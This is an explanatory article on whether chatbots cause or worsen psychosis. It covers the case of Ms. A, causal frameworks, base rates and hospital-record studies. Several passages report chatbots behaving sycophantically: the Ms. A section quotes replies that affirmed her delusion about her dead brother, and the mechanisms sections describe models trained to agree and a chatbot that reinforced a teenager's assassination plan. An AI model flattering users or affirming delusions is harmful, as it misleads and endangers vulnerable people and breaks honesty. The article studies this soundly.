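# How to establish whether chatbots cause psychological harm or attract people already at risk

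## The reports, the dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

AI-associated psychosis is psychosis that begins or worsens while a person is using an AI chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality, through delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear contrary evidence and that their culture does not share. AI-associated psychosis is not a formal diagnosis, and "associated" means only that the symptoms and the chatbot use occurred together. Whether the chatbot caused or worsened the symptoms remains open. Most of the known cases involve delusions, with few hallucinations and little disordered thinking. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) note in *An Echo Chamber of One* that some researchers therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

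### The case of Ms. A

In late 2025, four doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published a case that the university describes as probably the first in a peer-reviewed journal. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, knew of only one earlier psychiatric report of any kind, about a person who was poisoned by sodium bromide taken at a chatbot's suggestion and became psychotic. Their own patient, whom they call Ms. A, had only talked to a chatbot.

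Ms. A, a 26-year-old who worked in medicine, had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant (venlafaxine) and a prescription stimulant (methylphenidate). She had never been psychotic or manic. She understood how large language models work, though she had not used a chatbot before. After a stretch on call that left her 36 hours short of sleep, she began using GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, for routine queries and to find out about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had left an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy".

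Some of the replies included warnings that ChatGPT could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was not possible. Others listed traces of his life online and described "digital resurrection tools" as "emerging in real life". As her conviction grew, one reply read, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated, her thoughts raced, and she believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions resolved on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days.

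Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both earlier drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and used it for a kind of therapy and long conversations about a budding relationship. By then the service had moved her to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after air travel had again cut into her sleep, she went back to believing that she was in contact with her brother and also came to believe that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

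Five things changed in the three months before Ms. A's relapse. She came off the antipsychotic, went back on the stimulant and the antidepressant, resumed using the chatbot and missed sleep. We therefore can't tell from the relapse which of these changes brought the delusions back, though *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises the case roughly as a relapse on renewed chatbot use after the antipsychotic had stopped. Pierre and colleagues report that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, and they count this as evidence that the chatbot's role was coincidental. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a delusion that formed with a chatbot's help in the first episode could return without that help in the second.

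The first episode is better evidence, because the doctors had the conversation logs. People with psychosis have long believed that a television or radio was sending them messages, but the chatbot, unlike a television, answered her and developed her idea. Pierre and colleagues conclude that it clearly had a facilitating or mediating part in forming the delusion. Yet she consulted the chatbot after a day and a half without sleep, and the idea of something she was "supposed to find" seems to have been among her reasons for doing so. She may therefore have already held some of the belief. The logs show that the replies reinforced it, but no log could show whether it would have grown without them.

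### How the concern arose

In 2023, before the cases, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, conjectured in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*, the reasoning is that a chatbot seems alive but the user knows it is a machine, and this conflict could set off psychosis in someone predisposed to it. Augustin and colleagues give another part of the conjecture, that few users understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoid explanations.

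Press reports followed two years later. *Rolling Stone* wrote in May 2025 about people losing relatives to spiritual fantasies that chatbots had fed, and in June *Futurism* described users who had ended up in psychiatric detention or in jail. *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* published accounts that summer. Østergaard, whose conjecture now had apparent examples, called for systematic research, complaining in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that anecdotes were multiplying while evidence was lacking. Without waiting for such research, the US National Association of Attorneys General wrote to the leading AI companies in December 2025, saying that "sycophantic and delusional" output endangered the public, as Au Yeung and colleagues recount.

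Clinical reviews appeared in 2026 and took much of their material from the same newspapers. The most prominent, by Hamilton Morrin and colleagues in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, collected 20 cases from media reports and found recurring themes of spiritual awakening, a conscious AI and romance with one. Other papers proposed mechanisms. The evidence was thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject, of which six were conceptual and the other tested chatbots on invented users. Researchers have since begun to search hospital records for cases. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reported one such study in October.

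Most of the proposed mechanisms start from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy comes at least partly from training, because developers adjust models towards replies that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe how this could build into a loop. A user voices a suspicion and the chatbot affirms it. The user, now more confident, states the suspicion more strongly, and because the chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, the stronger version shapes the next reply. The title refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, put more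 weight on the person, and propose that existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is new. Patients in earlier decades found personal messages in radio and television broadcasts and later on the internet. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* treats chatbots as another example, though it grants that a fluent, responsive system can more easily appear authoritative or personal. On this view, a chatbot may supply the theme of a delusion in someone who would have had a delusion anyway. Augustin and colleagues suspect a shift from delusions about a technology to delusions that people build in conversation with it, but they call this a working hypothesis.

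### Three explanations

Karthik Sarma, one of the doctors who described Ms. A, told UCSF that there are at least three ways to explain why heavy chatbot use and psychosis occur together. Each implies a different counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot or with a different one. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so researchers in this field mostly try to estimate it from other people or other times.

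One possibility is that the chatbot causes the illness, as bad shellfish can sicken a healthy person who would have been fine after a different dinner. Sarma compares chatbots to lost sleep and certain drugs, which can precipitate psychosis. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, an interview from the fall of 2026, Sarma thought it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in a person with no underlying vulnerability, but added that "we don't know for sure". It is hard to establish that a person had no such vulnerability. Pierre and colleagues list what a newspaper account of a "previously healthy" person could easily miss, including an undiagnosed mild disorder, a relative with psychosis, a recent trauma, cannabis, or large amounts of caffeine. Ms. A had no history of psychosis, but she described a longstanding tendency to magical thinking.

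A chatbot may also worsen an illness already under way, much as running on a sprained ankle can make an injury that would have healed in a week last two months. In Sarma's account, such patients might have fallen ill in any case, but with the chatbot they became ill sooner or more severely. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a case in which drugs set off the mania and the chatbot then recast the patient's symptoms as a spiritual awakening. A chatbot can worsen an illness even when every reply is sensible. Sarma mentions a patient with health anxiety who described the same ache to ChatGPT 20 times a day and received sensible reassurance each time, which may have made the anxiety worse. Worsening an illness is as much an effect of the chatbot as causing one, and a psychosis that comes five years early, or lasts months instead of days,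 is a serious harm.

The remaining explanation is reverse causation, in which the illness, or its early stage, causes the chatbot use. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers at the start of a manic episode. The showers are a sign of the mania rather than a cause. Heavy chatbot use could also be a sign of illness, in which case taking the chatbot away would not change the illness's course. There is some reason to expect this. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that people in a first episode of psychosis often use search engines early on to look up their strange perceptions, and chatbots are replacing search engines.

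Reverse causation is especially hard to exclude because of the prodrome, the weeks to years of milder symptoms that often precede a first psychotic episode. A person in the prodrome may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and become preoccupied with odd ideas long before anyone seeks medical help. If that person starts using a chatbot in March and is diagnosed in hospital in June, they may already have been ill in March. Families and journalists usually date the start of the illness from when they noticed a change, which is probably too late.

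Any of these patterns can also be produced by a confounder, a third factor that raises both chatbot use and the risk of illness. Lonely people, for example, may talk to chatbots more and also be more prone to psychosis, so the two would go together even if chatbots did nothing. In Ms. A's case, the obvious candidate is lost sleep. She lost sleep on call at the hospital before she used the chatbot, so the effects of that loss belong to her job. The next night she lost sleep while using the chatbot, so that loss may be part of what the chatbot did to her. A researcher who ignores sleep will blame the chatbot for the effects of her hospital shift, but one who adjusts for all lost sleep will miss any harm the chatbot did by keeping her awake.

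More than one explanation can also be true of the same person. Early symptoms may draw someone to a chatbot whose replies then make the symptoms worse, which is the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe, starting from the illness. Among millions of users there are probably cases of more than one kind, and researchers have proposed finer divisions of the chatbot's role. It is therefore useful to ask how many cases of each kind there are, which a single case cannot show, however well documented.

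### The precedent of online radicalisation

Researchers faced a similar problem in the late 2010s, when critics accused YouTube and Facebook of leading ordinary users into extremism through automated recommendations, and sceptics replied that people with extreme views had gone looking for the material. That dispute, too, involved a system that personalised what each user saw, vivid individual stories, users who had chosen their own exposure, and companies that held most of the relevant data. Adam Enders and colleagues, cited by Au Yeung and colleagues, found an example of what self-selection can look like. Frequent social media users held more conspiracy beliefs, but the link depended on a prior disposition to see conspiracies. The methods and mistakes of that research largely carry over to chatbots, but there are differences. A recommendation system mostly picks from existing posts, so a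 researcher can open the same video that a user watched, whereas a chatbot generates its replies for one user in one conversation. Patients may also experience the two differently; *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* links recommendation feeds to fears of surveillance, and chatbots more to the sense of receiving a personal message. Chatbot researchers also have an easier outcome to study. Doctors diagnose psychosis by published criteria, and the rate of new cases before chatbots existed was roughly known, whereas scholars of radicalisation never agreed on what counted as a case, let alone on how many to expect.

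## Turning the accusation into a claim that can be tested

The accusation that chatbots cause psychosis covers several claims, which need different evidence. It can mean that chatbots cause illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well, that they bring an illness on sooner, or that they worsen an existing illness. Some people mean only that patients now have delusions about AI, which could be true even if chatbots had caused none of their illnesses.

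The phrase also covers harms that are not psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people may already be applying "AI psychosis" to mania without psychotic symptoms, and to an emotional dependence that looks more like a behavioural addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose that such dependence can interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. For example, a person who can't stop talking to a companion chatbot at night will lose sleep. But most dependent users will presumably never become psychotic, so a study that counted dependence and psychosis together could report a rise in "AI psychosis" that was almost entirely dependence.

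Chatbots may also do good, for example by advising someone who has begun to hear voices to see a doctor, months before a relative would have noticed anything. Earlier diagnosis could shorten the illness, though it would raise the number of recorded cases for a while. Benefits can also hide harms, because if chatbots caused 20 cases of psychosis and prevented 20 others, the overall rate would not change.

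### Four roles for the chatbot

In 2026 Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous published a classification in *The Lancet Digital Health* that several later papers have adopted. Flathers is a computer scientist, Roux sits on a patient advisory board, and Torous is a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis. They distinguish four roles that a chatbot can play:

- **Catalyst:** the chatbot sets off psychotic symptoms in a person with no history of them.
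- **Amplifier:** it worsens symptoms that the person already has.
- **Coauthor:** it develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges, and may encourage the user to act on it.
- **Object:** it is what the delusion is about. The user may believe, for instance, that it is conscious or is persecuting them.

Torous gives examples of the chatbot as coauthor, amplifier and object in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). His example of a coauthor is the chatbot that reinforced a British teenager's statement that he was an assassin, before the teenager broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen. His example of an amplifier is a chatbot whose pretend romance keeps awake all night a patient who had been managing a diagnosed illness well. For the chatbot as object, he imagines someone who is developing schizophrenia and decides that a chatbot has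 supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia.

Of the four, only the catalyst necessarily implies extra cases of psychosis. A chatbot that is the object of a delusion adds none, since the person would have had a delusion about something else. A coauthor may lead to more dangerous acts without increasing the number of patients. Whether an amplifier adds cases depends on whom the category includes. Torous describes patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, in whom a chatbot can cause relapses and longer episodes but not a first illness. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, extends the category to people in the prodrome. Some of them would never have developed full psychosis, so an amplifier in this wider sense can also produce new cases.

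The catalyst role is hard to identify. A doctor can check whether a patient has been psychotic before, but not whether the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot. A patient with no history of psychosis might have become ill anyway, since everyone who develops schizophrenia has a first episode. Torous accepts that the catalyst role is "very hard to prove" and thinks it is very rare. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) sorted patients' records into the four roles and found far more amplifiers than catalysts, but they too had to judge from the history in the notes.

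The two roles may also involve different psychology. Augustin and colleagues suggest that research on schizophrenia should help explain the amplifier, whereas the catalyst's effect on a previously healthy person may have more in common with how people come to believe conspiracy theories or join cults. If so, researchers who study only patients with psychotic disorders could miss how the catalyst works.

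Earlier onset has no category of its own. A woman who becomes ill at 22 instead of 25 because of a chatbot would look like a catalyst case, although she would have become ill anyway. Across a population, incidence (the number of new cases over a period, usually per 100,000 people per year) can distinguish earlier onset from additional cases. If chatbots suddenly brought every onset forward by a year in a country with a steady incidence of 30, doctors would see two years' cases in the first year, or 60 per 100,000 people, and incidence would then return to 30. If they were making people ill who would otherwise have stayed well, incidence would remain high for as long as people used chatbots.

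### Vulnerable people and real causes

Sceptics often point out that people who become psychotic while using chatbots already had a vulnerability, such as a relative with schizophrenia. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots endanger everyone equally, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist, told Scientific American (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*) that AI "can spark the downward spiral" but doesn't create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) fits chatbots into the stress-vulnerability model, an established account in which a predisposition and a stressor together produce psychosis.

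Chatbots could cause psychosis even if everyone who became psychotic was already vulnerable to it. Imagine a town of 100,000 residents, of whom only 1,000 are vulnerable to psychosis and nobody else can develop it. Over ten years, 100 of the vulnerable residents would fall ill without chatbots and 120 would fall ill with them. Investigators would find that all 120 patients were vulnerable, but 20 of them would have stayed well without chatbots. Those 20 became ill because of both the vulnerability and the chatbot, just as a fatal reaction to peanuts requires both the allergy and exposure to peanuts.

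The size of the effect depends on whom a researcher studies. In this town chatbots raise the ten-year risk by 2 in 100 among vulnerable people, but by only 2 in 10,000 among all residents. A study of the general public could easily miss an effect that would be obvious in a clinic for people at high risk.

### General and specific causation

The *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, defines general causation as whether an agent can cause a disease, and specific causation as whether it caused the disease in a particular person. Courts treat these as separate questions, but newspaper accounts tend to confuse them. Epidemiology mostly addresses general causation, by comparing how often groups of people fall ill.

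Both questions arise when a user sues. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man with no psychiatric diagnosis who began using ChatGPT for his son's assignment and, during a three-week spiral, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He has since sued OpenAI, and to link his illness to ChatGPT he would need evidence that a chatbot can cause such an illness and that this one caused his. Studies of illness rates mostly help with the first point, but they also give a starting estimate for the second, where his conversation logs are most useful.

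In the town, chatbots are a general cause of psychosis, since they raise the number of cases from 100 to 120. But if we pick one of the 120 patients at random, the chance that he is among the 20 extra cases is only one in six. If RR is the risk with chatbots divided by the risk without them, the extra cases as a share of all cases are:

(RR − 1) / RR = (1.2 − 1) / 1.2 = 1/6

The share exceeds one half only when RR is above 2, so lawyers in such cases look for an exposure that more than doubled the risk. The formula is a rough guide at best, because it assumes that the study has removed selection effects and confounders and that chatbots prevented no cases. It also does not account for earlier onset. Chatbots might have made all of the other 100 patients ill years sooner without changing the ten-year count. A patient's own history can also raise or lower the estimate substantially.

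### Writing an estimand

To test any of these claims, researchers must choose an estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to measure. It specifies a population, an exposure, a comparison, an outcome and a length of time. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) outlines a study of chatbots and teenage depression that defines most of these. The population is adolescents aged 13 to 17 who have never been diagnosed with depression. The exposure is chatbot use over 12 months, which researchers would measure by asking the teenagers and recording app use on their devices. The outcome is a depressive episode, identified by a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. The comparison is less definite, because the outline mentions that chatbots displace other activities but does not state what the teenagers would be doing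 instead.

A similar outline for psychosis could take people aged 18 to 35 who use a chatbot at least once a week and have never had a psychotic episode. For 12 months their chatbot would run on a more sycophantic model, and the comparison would be the same 12 months with a less sycophantic one. The outcome would be a first psychotic episode of any kind, diagnosed by a clinician who did not know which model the person had used. If 60 in every 100,000 would fall ill with the first model and 50 with the second (both figures are invented), then:

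extra cases = 60 − 50 = 10 per 100,000 people over 12 months

The words "of any kind" are essential because a study that counted only delusions about AI could find a large increase when patients' delusions had merely shifted from television to AI. Twelve months is also too short to distinguish new illness from earlier onset. If researchers followed the same people for ten years and the comparison group caught up, the extra cases in the first year were probably illnesses that would have developed later anyway.

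Changing one or two parts of the estimand changes the claim being tested. For example, a study could measure days in hospital among people who have already had a psychotic episode, which would test whether the chatbot makes an existing illness worse. The estimand also determines whether to adjust for lost sleep. A study of the chatbot's total effect on a person should not adjust for sleep lost to late-night conversations, because that loss is part of the effect.

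### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot appears harmful can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a man lies awake at night, suspecting that his neighbours are monitoring him, and asks a sycophantic chatbot about it. Without a chatbot, he might go back to sleep or ring his sister. A less sycophantic model might ask how he has been sleeping and suggest a doctor. A web search might lead him to a page about paranoia, or to a forum full of people who believe the same about their own neighbours.

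Suppose, again with invented numbers, that among 100,000 people like him 60 would become psychotic with the sycophantic chatbot, 50 with the less sycophantic one, 55 with neither a chatbot nor a search engine, and 65 if they took the same questions to a search engine. The sycophantic chatbot then causes 10 more cases than the less sycophantic one and 5 more than using neither a chatbot nor a search engine, but 5 fewer than searching the web. All three results would be correct. A parent deciding whether a teenager should have a chatbot at all needs to compare it with what the teenager would do instead, while a company choosing between two versions needs to compare those versions. Companies do face that choice. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional premises.

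Evidence of benefit depends on the comparison too. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* mentions early evidence that mental health programmes using generative AI work better than a waiting list. People on a waiting list are not yet getting the treatment, so the result doesn't show how these programmes compare with a therapist. It is also weak evidence about people who use chatbots outside any treatment.

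### An exposure that keeps changing

Researchers running a drug trial can assume that every patient in a group gets the same pill. Chatbot companies replace the model every few months, often under the same product name, so a person who used "ChatGPT" throughout 2025 used several different systems. Parikh and colleagues add that the replies adapt to each user, which makes daily use of one chatbot a different treatment for every person. Statisticians usually assume that a treatment comes in one version and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI violates both assumptions, the second because one person's use can alter what algorithms show to other people.

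Because chatbots tailor their replies to the user, counting how often a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions can be a misleading measure of exposure in research on psychosis. A chatbot can only endorse a delusion that the user has expressed, so people who are already ill will receive more endorsements, and a high count may be a result of the illness. The model version is a better measure, at least where the company decides which version people get. Researchers can then treat access to that version as the exposure and average over the different conversations it leads to. Trials of psychotherapy do much the same, since no two patients hear the same words from a therapist.

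Hours of use are also a crude measure of dose. Parikh and colleagues recommend recording how long people use chatbots, which systems they use, for what purpose, and how much they depend on them. They expect that moderate use could be beneficial and extreme use harmful, so a study testing for a steady rise in risk might find nothing. Torous would look for conversations of thousands of messages, users who think the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps the use of voice instead of text.

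### How researchers took apart a slogan about YouTube

The charge that YouTube's recommendations radicalised ordinary viewers was also a slogan. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, replaced it with separate accounts of supply and demand. On the supply side, one person with a webcam could produce an hour of political video in an hour, recommendations helped viewers find it, and donations could pay for more. The demand came from people whose views no television channel catered for, some of them isolated or out of work and with a lot of spare time. Munger and Phillips argued that it was premature to discuss how far-right videos changed their audience before asking whether that audience already existed.

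Munger and Phillips then counted uploads and views on 35 right-wing channels, which they sorted into three groups by how extreme they were. From mid-2017, views of the two more extreme groups fell steeply, even as those channels produced more videos. Views of mainstream conservative channels held steady or grew. This counts against the idea that a greater supply of extreme videos creates a larger audience for them. Munger and Phillips suggested that many early viewers were conservatives who watched extreme channels because they could find nothing closer to their own views, and who left once they could. The decline began well before January 2019, when YouTube started to demote such videos, but they acknowledged that unannounced changes to the algorithm might have contributed, and that the videos might still radicalise their keenest viewers.

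Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who had studied how users moved between these channels, was only partly persuaded. In *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"* (2019), his reply to an early draft, he pointed out that YouTube had banned three of the five most-viewed far-right channels in his data, so some of the missing viewers might have followed them to other sites. He also thought that an audience with fixed opinions could not explain why users moved towards more extreme channels over time. This second objection is strong, because total view counts cannot show whether any individual changed.

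The dispute stayed open, but it was now about things researchers could measure. In a project for the US Social Science Research Council's *Social Data Research Fellowship*, Munger planned to test whether viewers' comments on a channel's earlier videos predicted what it made later. If ideologues were making the extreme videos, YouTube should demote or ban them, but if creators were making them for money, it would make more sense to stop paying for such videos.

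For chatbots, supply is the model's replies, and demand is the people who arrive and what they ask. If the replies do the damage, companies should change the model, whereas if people arrive already ill, it may help more to direct them to care. Munger and Phillips counted uploads and views separately, but that isn't possible with chatbots, because each reply exists only in answer to a user. Researchers can instead send the same messages to two models, or compare what happens to similar people who were given different models.

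### What each explanation predicts

An older edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which is written for judges, includes timing, dose and the effect of stopping an exposure among the standard tests of general causation. Model versions and total incidence provide two more tests. If chatbots cause illness, the total number of cases must eventually rise, unless chatbots prevent as many cases as they cause.

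No single test is enough. Heavy use before a diagnosis fits nearly every explanation, since the prodrome also comes before the diagnosis. Withdrawal is easy to misread, because a patient who stays ill without the chatbot may still have become ill because of it. Total incidence doesn't measure relapses. The table therefore shows what each explanation would predict on all five points if it alone were true, although several probably operate at once.

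| Explanation | Timing | Dose | Model version | Withdrawal of the chatbot | Total incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cause illness in people who would have stayed well | Heavy use starts before the earliest symptoms | Risk rises with use among equally vulnerable people | More new cases with more sycophantic models | Fewer new cases; existing illness may continue | Rises and stays higher |
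| Chatbots bring illness forward | First episodes come sooner than they otherwise would | Heavier users fall ill younger | Younger patients with more sycophantic models | Later onset in people not yet ill | Rises, then returns to about its old level |
| Chatbots worsen existing illness | Symptoms come first, then worsen after heavy use | Severity and length of episodes rise with use | Worse episodes with more sycophantic models | Faster recovery or fewer relapses | Little change in first episodes; more relapses and hospital days |
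| Early illness causes chatbot use | Symptoms start before use increases | The link disappears among people with the same early symptoms | No difference in illness | No change in the illness | No change |
| A confounder, such as isolation, causes both | The confounder comes before both | The link disappears among equally isolated people | No difference | No change if the isolation remains | No change unless isolation itself becomes more common |
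| AI is only the subject of the delusion | The illness begins, then AI enters the delusion | Heavier users have more delusions about AI, but not more delusions | The theme may differ; the number of cases does not | The theme may change; the illness continues | No change |
| Chatbots send ill people to care sooner | Symptoms start when they would have anyway, but diagnosis comes sooner | Users spend less time ill before treatment | Earlier diagnosis with models that recommend a doctor | Later diagnosis | Recorded cases rise for a time; true incidence does not |

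## Counting cases and working out how many would occur anyway

Many people become psychotic every year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and as chatbots spread, more of these patients will happen to be users. To interpret any count of users who became ill, researchers need to know how many would have become ill anyway.

### The expected number of cases

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined the results of studies published before ChatGPT existed. They estimated 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people per year among adults aged 18 to 64, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. If we round the rate to 25 and apply it to a billion chatbot users, then:

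expected cases = 1,000,000,000 × 25 / 100,000 = 250,000 a year

About 4,800 users would therefore develop a psychotic disorder every week even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose that one user in 100 talks to a chatbot for hours a day, and that these heavy users are otherwise like everyone else. About 2,500 of them would develop a psychotic disorder each year anyway, so newspapers could report a true case every day even if chatbots had made no one ill.

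The calculation assumes that chatbot users resemble the people in those studies, especially in age and country. The table applies other rates from the same review to a billion users. The rates for the two age groups come from a single study of five European countries and Brazil.

| Rate applied to all users | New cases per 100,000 people a year | Expected cases among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
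| People aged 60 to 64 | 5.5 | 55,000 |
| Lowest local rate (Santiago, Spain) | 6.3 | 63,000 |
| Combined estimate, ages 18 to 64 | 26.6 | 266,000 |
| People aged 18 to 24 | 44.2 | 442,000 |
| Highest rate (a US study) | 90.0 | 900,000 |

If chatbot users are younger than the general adult population, the expected number is probably higher than 250,000. Differences between countries are harder to allow for, because 79% of the studies came from Europe and very few from Africa or South America. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an OpenAI statement that by May 2025 ChatGPT adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Jongsma and colleagues found similar average rates in richer and poorer countries, but they had too few studies from poorer countries to compare them formally.

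Recorded incidence depends on the method of counting as much as on the place. For schizophrenia and related illnesses (psychoses that are not part of mania or depression), studies that counted patients arriving at a service for the first time found 17.4 new cases per 100,000 people a year, while studies that used registers covering a whole population found 90.9. If a country switched from the first method to the second while chatbot use was spreading, its recorded incidence could rise about fivefold even if no more people were becoming ill.

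A large base rate doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised every user's risk by a tenth, they would cause 25,000 extra cases a year among a billion users. The total, 275,000, would still be well within the base rate's confidence interval of 220,000 to 317,000 cases. A harm on that scale could go unnoticed in national statistics for years.

### Searching hospital records

Two teams have looked for cases in patients' notes. Bergson and colleagues searched for AI-related keywords in the notes of patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and two raters then read the notes and removed accidental matches. This left 73 of the 215,712 patients. The raters judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28, whom they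 classified as having AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something ordinary, such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. Raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, and a catalyst in only three. One case fitted no category, and none fitted coauthor. The high number of first episodes is compatible with the low number of catalyst cases because a chatbot can amplify symptoms during the prodrome, the early phase before full psychosis, and because a person can have other psychiatric illnesses before ever becoming psychotic. Sixteen of the 28 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital and 25 had taken psychiatric medication, so few were previously healthy, unlike the people described in newspaper stories.

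The 28 patients make up 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care at Vanderbilt, or about one in 7,700. That total includes people with depression, anxiety and other conditions, who could not have counted as cases because the search excluded anyone without a psychotic diagnosis. If one patient in 20 had such a diagnosis (an invented figure), the 28 would make up 0.26% of those who could have counted. Neither percentage is the risk of using a chatbot, which researchers could calculate only if they knew how many of the patients used one.

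Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in a Danish region of 1.4 million people. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of them. Delusions were the main problem in 11 cases. Others involved suicidal thoughts, self-harm, eating disorders or compulsive checking, so the Danish 38 and the Vanderbilt 28 are not counts of the same thing. The 11 patients with delusions make up 0.02% of the Danish patients, which is fairly close to Vanderbilt's share.

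At the base rate of 25 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, a region of 1.4 million would have about 350 a year, or nearly 1,000 during the study. Even if chatbots had caused all 11 illnesses outright, they would have added about 1% to the region's new cases. Some of the 11 patients had probably been ill for years. But this calculation covers only recorded cases, and there are good reasons to think the notes missed most of the relevant chatbot use.

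The Danish researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks. Comparing these 52 patients with the 38 doesn't give a reliable ratio of benefit to harm, because a psychiatrist has an obvious reason to record that a chatbot encouraged a patient's paranoia but little reason to record that it helped with a letter to the landlord.

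### Who gets asked

Ascertainment bias is distortion that occurs when some cases are more likely than others to be noticed, asked about or recorded. The Danish records suggest that it can be large, since only 126 of about 54,000 patients (0.2%) had any mention of a chatbot in their notes. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 19.2% of young people surveyed in the US had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of those had told nobody. The populations and dates differ, but it seems very unlikely that so few Danish psychiatric patients used chatbots. Østergaard, quoted in Aarhus University's *New research*, calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg", and Petrova notes that the patients' doctors did not routinely ask about chatbot use.

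Clinicians probably ask about chatbot use selectively, which would make the recorded cases unrepresentative as well as too few. A young man who says that a machine has become conscious is likely to be asked about ChatGPT, but a woman of 60 who believes that her neighbours are poisoning her may not be, even if she has discussed the poison with a chatbot every night for a month. The records would then make AI-associated psychosis appear to affect mainly young people and to involve mainly delusions about AI.

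Selective asking could also partly explain why first episodes made up 61% of the AI psychosis group at Vanderbilt but only 18% of the patients who used chatbots for ordinary purposes. Doctors usually take a detailed history when a patient first becomes psychotic, but may skip questions about recent habits with someone they have treated for ten years. Long-standing patients also have far more notes, so there are more places where ordinary chatbot use, such as asking for a recipe, might be mentioned. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them and therefore especially vulnerable to a chatbot's replies. Both explanations are plausible, and they are compatible.

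The share of cases that staff detect also changes over time. A clinic where chatbots worsen the delusions of 100 patients every year might ask 2% of them about chatbots in 2023 and 20% in 2026, after three years of news stories. It would then record two cases in 2023 and 20 in 2026, a tenfold rise with no change in the number of patients harmed. The Danish notes did show an increase, and Østergaard told Aarhus University that part of it was probably due to greater awareness among staff.

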